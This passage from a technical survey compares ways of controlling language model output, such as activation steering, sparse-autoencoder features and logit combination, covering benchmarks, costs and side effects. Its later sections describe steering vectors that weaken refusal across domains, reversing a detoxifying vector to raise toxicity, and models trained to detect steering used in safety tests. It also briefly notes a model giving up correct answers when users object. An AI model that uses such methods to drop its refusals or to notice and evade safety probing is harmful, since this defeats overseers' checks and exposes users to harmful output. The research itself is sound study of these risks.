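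The ranking reversed when the goal was to remove toxicity. Macocco and colleagues gave the models prompts designed to provoke toxic text, and all three steering methods reduced toxicity more than prompting or fine-tuning did. Even the instruction-tuned models usually became at least slightly less toxic. A plausible reason is that the provocation can weaken an instruction to be polite in the same prompt, whereas a vector acts on the hidden states whatever the prompt contains. Toxicity was the only attribute they tried to remove, so the reversal may not hold for removing other attributes.

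All of these findings depend on an LLM judge, OLMo 2 32B. To check it, the researchers graded a sample of texts themselves without knowing which method had produced them. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The version they used gives a two-point disagreement twice the weight of a one-point disagreement.

| Grade | Texts | Same grade | Kappa |
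|---|---|---|---|
| Concept added | 1,188 | 84% | 0.78 |
| Fluency | 1,188 | 85% | 0.62 |
| Instruction following | 1,188 | 69% | 0.46 |
| Toxicity removed | 200 | 86% | 0.86 |

On a small shared set, the human raters agreed with each other at 0.82. The judge was weakest on instruction following because it was too lenient. For example, a model asked to "explain a belief" might define the word "belief", and the judge accepted this as a full answer while the human raters did not. The study's conclusions about adding concepts and removing toxicity are therefore better supported than those about instruction following.

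Perplexity was no use as a measure of fluency, since its rank correlation with the judge's fluency grade was zero across 48 combinations of model and method. A text that repeated "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.3, while the well-formed question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had one of 50.3. The number of different words divided by the total number of words had a correlation of 0.81 with the same grade. This ratio worked because repetition was the main fault in these texts, and it might miss subtler damage.

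### Steering mathematical reasoning and format

The AxBench ranking of SAEs below the difference in means does not hold for every task. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) tested both methods on arithmetic word problems with the base versions of Gemma 2. To find a feature for step-by-step reasoning, Xie looked for features that were among the most active at the last token when the prompt included eight worked examples, but not when it left them out.

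At a constant strength, steering with the feature made the model repeat a single word, as in "Since Since Since". Xie therefore reduced the strength as the answer went on:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha}{(1 + \omega t)^k},$$

where $t$ is the number of tokens already written. With $\alpha = 400$, $\omega = 0.5$ and $k = 3$, the strength is 400 for the first token, 50 for the third and about 3 for the ninth. The feature therefore mainly affects how the answer begins.

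The table shows the 9B model's accuracy on four sets of problems. An answer counts as correct if its last number is right.

| Method | GSM8K | ASDiv | MAWPS | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 22.3% | 72.7% | 80.2% | 64.7% |
| Difference in means | 53.4% | 70.5% | 79.7% | 54.5% |
| Adding the word "First" | 53.9% | 69.0% | 79.2% | 55.6% |
| SAE feature | 49.1% | 73.6% | 82.1% | 68.6% |
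| Adding the word "to" | 48.7% | 73.5% | 81.6% | 67.5% |
| Eight worked examples | 69.6% | 82.3% | 94.7% | 80.6% |

The SAE feature beat the difference in means on three of the four sets, and on all four with the 2B model. However, each method did about as well as a single added word. The difference in means made answers start with "First", and adding that word directly gave nearly the same accuracy. Sinii and colleagues found something similar with the word "To". The comparison between the two steering methods was therefore largely a comparison between two opening words. A prompt with worked examples beat both methods by a wide margin. The SAE feature also had an advantage in tuning, since its scores on GSM8K and SVAMP come from different values of $k$, each the best of several.

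Xie also tested control of format on the instruction-tuned 9B model. The steered model saw the request without the formatting instruction.

| Format | Difference in means | Best SAE feature | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 97.6% | 43.9% | – |
| Lowercase | 95.6% | 92.2% | 80.0% |
| Uppercase | 65.5% | 81.6% | 70.1% |

Each format was tested on only 82 to 90 prompts, so the SAE's lead over the instruction on uppercase could be chance. The lead of both steering methods on lowercase is more convincing. The best feature for uppercase had a Neuronpedia label about rules and conditions in user agreements, so searching the labels for "capital letters" would not have found it.

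SAE steering failed when the task was to include particular words. The most active features were almost the same with and without the instruction, so there was no suitable feature to choose. This is a basic limit of picking single features, because there may be no feature that captures the difference between instructions to use different words.

### SAE steering in diffusion language models

The strongest results for SAEs come from diffusion models. In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) trained SAEs on four of them and steered toward positive sentiment, sport as a topic, and a formal or informal style. For each attribute and layer, they took the 20 features whose activation differed most clearly between labelled texts with and without the attribute, and shifted each feature by the average difference. They did not rely on automatic labels to choose the features.

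They found that attributes emerge at different times. In one small model, MDLM, the features for topic reached half of their final change after 2% of the generation steps, compared with 23% for sentiment. Their adaptive method therefore steers hardest when an attribute normally emerges. The table shows results for the two larger models, averaged over the three attributes. The attribute score is a classifier's average confidence, and an LLM judge graded fluency from 1 to 5.

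| Method | LLaDA 8B: attribute | LLaDA 8B: fluency | Dream 7B: attribute | Dream 7B: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 35.1% | 3.56 | 30.8% | 3.75 |
| Prompting | 63.6% | 3.15 | 54.1% | 3.57 |
| Difference in means | 52.8% | 3.41 | 95.5% | 2.96 |
| SAE, constant strength | 95.0% | 2.56 | 99.5% | 2.05 |
| SAE, adaptive strength | 84.8% | 2.97 | 98.8% | 2.21 |

SAE steering controlled the attributes much better than prompting did, but produced less fluent text. The rule for choosing the strength partly explains both results, because it favors steering as strongly as its limits on fluency and perplexity allow. For each method, Zhou and colleagues took the setting with the highest attribute score among those that kept fluency above half of its original level and, where they considered perplexity reliable, kept perplexity below 100.

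On Dream, many users would prefer steering with the difference in means, which scored about three points lower on the attribute but produced noticeably better text. Its success there suggests that the steering vector in An and Han's study of the same model failed because of how they built or applied it. On LLaDA, the difference in means had little effect and left fluency almost unchanged, so it may have needed to be applied more strongly.

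Adaptive timing was a clearer success. When Zhou and colleagues compared settings with equal attribute scores, adaptive timing produced better text than constant strength in 82% of cases. This advantage applies only to diffusion models, though, because an ordinary model writes each token only once.

### Why the rankings differ

Prompting wins most easily when the model understands the request and is willing to follow it. AxBench tests instruction-tuned models on mentioning a topic, which suits prompting. Steering has looked better where prompting is weak, as with Zhou and colleagues' diffusion models or with prompts that provoke toxic text. CLAS's lead over prompting came entirely from harmful requests and toxic writing, which the models mostly refused when prompted. However, Xie's results show that base models that respond poorly to a bare question can still respond well to examples.

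Results also depend on how success is measured. AxBench gives no credit to a response that ignores the user's question. Zhou and colleagues had LLaDA and Dream continue neutral openings such as "I think this is", so there was no question to ignore, and a strongly steered text could still score well. SAE steering that replaces Montgomery with Beijing would fail on AxBench but might pass Zhou and colleagues' test.

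A steering vector that does well on prompts like those used to build it may do much worse in an application. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports a test of 36 vectors built from prompts that ask for a style. The traits were significantly weaker when the vectors were applied to summaries and emails. Combining up to four vectors weakened the traits further and made the text less coherent.

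The benchmark *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tests steering on more realistic tasks. One part covers five requirements that a program can check, including lowercase text, a one-sentence answer and a fixed closing sentence. All three models followed instructions better with prompting than with any steering method. This does not necessarily contradict Xie's result for lowercase, since a method can lead on one requirement and still have a lower overall score.

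Another part tests whether a model with access to tools correctly decides to use one, ask for missing information or decline. On Qwen3-8B, a steering vector scored 42.0% on this first decision, slightly above prompting's 40.5%. But prompting did better when Cai and colleagues measured success in the follow-up, scoring 24.5% to the vector's 16.3%.

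## Access, running cost and unwanted effects

Logit combination requires access to the model's next-token scores and control over which token comes next. Activation steering requires access to the model's hidden states, which usually means running an open model on one's own or rented hardware.

### What each method needs

| Method | Access to the model | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Text only | An instruction |
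| Classifier-free guidance | Token scores under two prompts | An instruction |
| SWAI | Token scores | A word table from labelled text |
| FUDGE | Token scores | A classifier trained on labelled text |
| DExperts | Token scores | Two fine-tuned models with the same vocabulary |
| Steering vector | Hidden states | Contrasting texts, usually a few hundred |
| SAE feature | Hidden states | An SAE for that model and layer, and a search for the feature |

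DExperts needs its models to share a vocabulary because it adds their scores token by token. If the main model has a single token for "weddings" and the expert splits the word into three, the expert has no matching score to add. A FUDGE classifier can avoid this problem by taking each candidate as ordinary text. Steering vectors and SAEs are tied even more closely to one model because their directions are meaningful only in that model's hidden states.

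Controlling more attributes requires more labelled text. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) used 300 examples for each of eight kinds of social bias, or 2,400 in all. Training an SAE requires no labels, but Anthropic notes that it takes considerable computing power. If an SAE is trained on 4 billion tokens and a steering vector is computed from 600 texts of 100 tokens each, the language model has to process about 67,000 times as much text for the SAE. Public collections of trained SAEs, such as Gemma Scope, make this training unnecessary, but only for the models and layers they cover.

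### What commercial services allow

Some of the strongest commercial models no longer give developers token scores. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers cannot request log probabilities when a model reasons before answering, and they cannot switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. This rules out FUDGE, DExperts and classifier-free guidance on those two models. Astra does not support fine-tuning either, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. (OpenAI also offers "mid-turn steering", but this means sending the model further instructions while it works.)

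OpenAI documents another setting, logit bias, which adds a fixed number between −100 and 100 to the scores of chosen tokens. This would be enough to implement a simple word table. The GPT-6 guide does not mention logit bias, so developers would have to test whether the new models accept it.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets programs written for OpenAI's models use Claude. The interface ignores requests for log probabilities and logit bias without returning an error, so a program could appear to work while applying no control.

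Dong (2025) announced log probabilities for Google's Gemini models in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. But J_Kvt reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return them, while the older 2.5 Flash did. This is one user's report, and Google has released newer models since.

None of this documentation describes a way to read or change hidden states. Two companies have withdrawn public services based on feature steering. Anthropic took its Golden Gate model offline after a day. The interpretability company Goodfire promoted a commercial service in 2024 as a kind of fine-tuning without data, but it has since deprecated its SAE demo and programming interface, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. Visitors can still try feature steering on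 Neuronpedia, the website whose feature labels AxBench used.

### The work for each token

The computation and memory estimates below are for a model with 9 billion parameters and dimensions like those of Gemma 2 9B, whose hidden states have 3,584 numbers. They assume two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a multiplication and an addition) and two bytes of memory per number, and they exclude the computation for attending to earlier tokens. Under these assumptions, the unmodified model needs 18 billion operations per token and 18 GB of memory for its weights.

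| Method | Extra operations per token | Increase | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector or decoder direction, one layer | 3,584 | under 0.0001% | 7 KB |
| Clamping with one feature's weights | about 14,000 | under 0.0001% | 14 KB |
| Full SAE encode and decode, 131,072 features | 1.9 billion | 10% | 1.9 GB |
| DExperts, two 1-billion-parameter models | 4 billion | 22% | 4 GB |
| Classifier-free guidance | 18 billion | 100% | 1.4 GB |
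| FUDGE, 100-million-parameter classifier, 200 candidates | 40 billion | 222% | 0.2 GB |

The SAE figures show how much work the shortcut for clamping saves. The full SAE is needed only if the program also has to monitor or alter many other features.

Guidance uses the same weights for both passes, so its extra memory holds a second set of keys and values. The 1.4 GB in the table is for a 4,000-token text. DExperts and FUDGE also need some memory for keys and values, but the table leaves that memory out.

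The increase in running time can be much smaller than the increase in operations. When a model serves one user, the hardware often spends more time reading weights from memory than calculating. If the program runs both guidance passes together, it reads the weights only once. FUDGE can likewise process its 200 candidates together and read the small classifier once. On a server that already handles many requests at a time, the extra operations add more running time. In the DIAL study, the model kept 41–86% of its normal throughput with guidance.

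Prompting is also cheap, so saving the cost of an instruction is rarely a good reason to steer. At the prices OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra, a 200-token instruction adds 0.2 cents to a request, while a 500-token answer costs 2.5 cents.

Finding good settings can take more compute than using them. A full search over layers and strengths took 110 runs per behaviour in *Sweep Less, Steer More*. DExperts requires fine-tuning two models before anyone can choose a strength.

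### Knowledge and reasoning

Steering can make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the attribute being steered. In 2024, Anthropic tested 29 features related to social and political bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. For all 29, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed little while the steering factor stayed between −5 and 5, but fell sharply outside that range. *Steering Language Model Refusal* (2024) found larger unwanted effects from SAE steering, which lowered scores for factual recall and reasoning and made the model refuse more harmless requests.

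More recent results with steering vectors differ between models. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) describes scores on MMLU and TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, as virtually unchanged. Most changes were below 5%, but the largest it lists were 8.5 and 12.3 points. In *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026), steering toward different personas at different points in the reasoning raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by 0.8 to 4.4 points in three models. It cut Phi-4-reasoning's accuracy from 53.0% to 38.5%.

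The side effects a developer finds also depend on the test. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used MMLU and two tests of open-ended answers, and found MMLU the most sensitive to steering. One of its methods steers only at tokens where the hidden state falls on the wrong side of a boundary for honesty. On Llama 3.3 70B, neutral tokens also fell on the wrong side, so the method steered text that needed no correction and MMLU accuracy dropped considerably. A developer who checked only the quality of conversation might have missed this drop. However, a drop on MMLU may partly reflect a vector that favours one answer letter, so it helps to test knowledge with free answers as well.

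### Effects on other behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) provide the most systematic evidence on how steering one behaviour affects others. They started with 67 behaviours, such as conciseness and harmful-intent detection, and found working steering vectors for 47 to 52 of them in each of three models. They steered only at strengths that kept the text intact, and an LLM judge graded every response for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

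Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. Significant effects were typically 0.20–0.25 points. Random vectors changed the grades by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the effects.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Many vectors made responses either more elaborate, with more explanation and initiative, or more terse. Steering toward thoroughness is therefore likely to cause many related changes.

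Side effects were sometimes asymmetrical. In Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. A common safety check measures how similar two steering vectors are, but similarity is the same in both directions, so the check can't capture this asymmetry. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation. For example, a vector that looks unrelated to refusal may still change how often the model refuses.

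Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects without steering the model. They used unsteered text to learn how a change at one layer affects a later layer, then applied a probe for each behaviour at the later layer. This method predicted the direction of 68–78% of the side effects it flagged, which makes it useful for deciding what to test but too unreliable to replace testing.

Some side effects arise because the target concept is related to other concepts. In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B rated the emotions in short stories. Steering it toward sadness raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The effect on another emotion correlated with how close that emotion was to the target in the model's ratings ($r = 0.65$). A sadder story is normally less happy, so the lower happiness ratings are hardly a fault, but the higher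 anger ratings could be.

Other changes are harder to predict. In an example from *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026), a model given a statement about being organised replied that it had no personal preferences. After steering, it exclaimed that it would say the same about itself. In the same study, steering also changed the emotional tone and how often the model offered alternatives.

In research on social bias, a feature's label was a poor guide to its side effects. When Anthropic raised the factor for a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5, the gender bias score rose by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration. Features for neutrality and for multiple perspectives, however, reduced bias in all nine categories tested. In a small preliminary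 test, prompting had similar side effects, so they may not be specific to steering. All these results come from multiple-choice questions and an old model.

Sometimes steering cannot easily reduce an unwanted behaviour without also reducing a wanted one. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tried to stop Qwen3-4B from giving up correct answers when a user objected. Steering reduced the rate at which it did so from 6.1% to zero, but also reduced the rate at which it corrected wrong answers from 13.8% to 1.5%, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. The vector had made the model less likely to change any answer. Applying it only where a classifier predicted that the first answer was right improved accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

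### Reversing the sign

A steering vector that reduces an attribute can usually increase it when its sign is reversed. To a first approximation, adding the vector changes each token's score by a fixed amount for a given text, and subtracting it changes each score by the same amount in the opposite direction. For example, if an insult has a probability of 1% and a vector or word table lowers its score by 2 without changing any other score, its probability falls to 0.14%. With the sign reversed, it rises to 6.9%. Swapping the expert and anti-expert in DExperts has the same effect, so publishing a tool for reducing toxicity also gives people a way to increase it.

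*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes a vector that shifts which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. Without steering, the model obeyed a user's request for JSON and returned a simple one-line object. With the vector subtracted, it followed the request more emphatically and returned a nested object. Adding and subtracting a vector rarely have exactly opposite effects, because later layers respond differently to the two changes.

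Users can also get the sign wrong by accident. A feature label such as "gender bias awareness" names a topic but doesn't indicate whether strengthening the feature will increase or reduce bias. The comparison used to build a vector can cause the same problem. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, stored users' preferences as changes to hidden states and added them back in later conversations. The model recalled a dislike as a like unless the vector was built by subtracting the opposite preference. For example, a vector for disliking coffee that is built by subtracting neutral text may represent mostly coffee and little of the dislike.

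### Steering vectors that cause broader harm

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* tested whether a steering vector can transfer the effect to a model that has had no such training.

The researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code, then ran the fine-tuned and original models on the same 6,000 programming requests. They used the average difference between the two models' hidden states as the steering vector. For the largest Qwen3.5 model, they added this vector to the original model at four of its 64 layers, at every token of the prompt and the next three steps. The table shows how often each version gave a coherent, harmful answer to the requests in StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark.

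| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in all six models, but the comparison is uneven because steering added three times the average difference at several layers. In a test of different strengths on Qwen3.5 27B, the rate of harmful answers was only 0.3% when the difference was added once (a strength of 1) and peaked at 37.4% at a strength of 2.5.

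The benchmark also consists of harmful requests, so it mainly measures whether the model stops refusing. Emergent misalignment originally meant something broader, including harmful views in answers to innocent questions. The results therefore show clearly that a vector from one narrow domain can weaken refusal across many domains, but they provide less evidence about the model's general character.

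Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code caused no comparable increase, so the harm depends on the data used to create the vector. But the study also cites earlier work in which vectors intended for harmless purposes, either reducing unnecessary refusals or producing JSON, made it easier to get harmful answers from a model.

### Evidence on logit combination

The study of 67 behaviours, the bias tests and the misalignment tests cover only activation steering, so they cannot show which family of methods has fewer side effects. Other tests provide some evidence about logit combination. In Diaconescu and colleagues' comparison, the expert pair kept more MMLU accuracy than activation steering did. Strong classifier-free guidance made arithmetic worse, and an expert trained on film reviews shifted unrelated text toward the topic of films.

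Logit combination can also transfer emergent misalignment. Suppose the expert is the main model after fine-tuning on insecure code, with scores $z^{\text{ft}}$, and the anti-expert is the unmodified main model, with scores $z$. At a strength of 1, the DExperts formula gives

$$z + (z^{\text{ft}} - z) = z^{\text{ft}}.$$

The result is exactly the fine-tuned model, faults included, so combining next-token scores doesn't protect against bad training data. Smaller experts might transfer less of the harm, or different parts of it.

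### Whether a model can notice steering

Researchers sometimes steer a model during safety tests, for example to bring out behaviour it might otherwise hide, and they usually assume that the model cannot detect the steering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, tested this assumption by fine-tuning seven models to report whether someone had added a vector to their hidden states and which concept it represented.

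After being trained to detect steering, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the steering vectors for 121 concepts absent from the training data and named the concept in 71.2% of cases. None of the seven models reported steering when there was none. Before this training, detection rates were at most 8.1%, so the results don't describe ordinary models.

The ability was also narrow. Gemma 2 9B detected most vectors that pointed in a similar direction to its training vectors, even those from a different method. It detected at most 9% of vectors from methods that gave quite different directions, and rarely detected random noise of the same size.

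Training the models to detect steering vectors did not make them harder to steer. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them toward wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the intended wrong answer more often after the training than before. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. The rates rose partly because the original models more often produced garbled text under strong steering, which did not count as the intended wrong answer. The training also cut Gemma's MMLU accuracy from 73.9% to 51.1%.

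Logit combination doesn't add a vector to the activations, so the model has none to detect. It could still learn to detect the control from the text, since its response would include some words to which it had assigned low probability.
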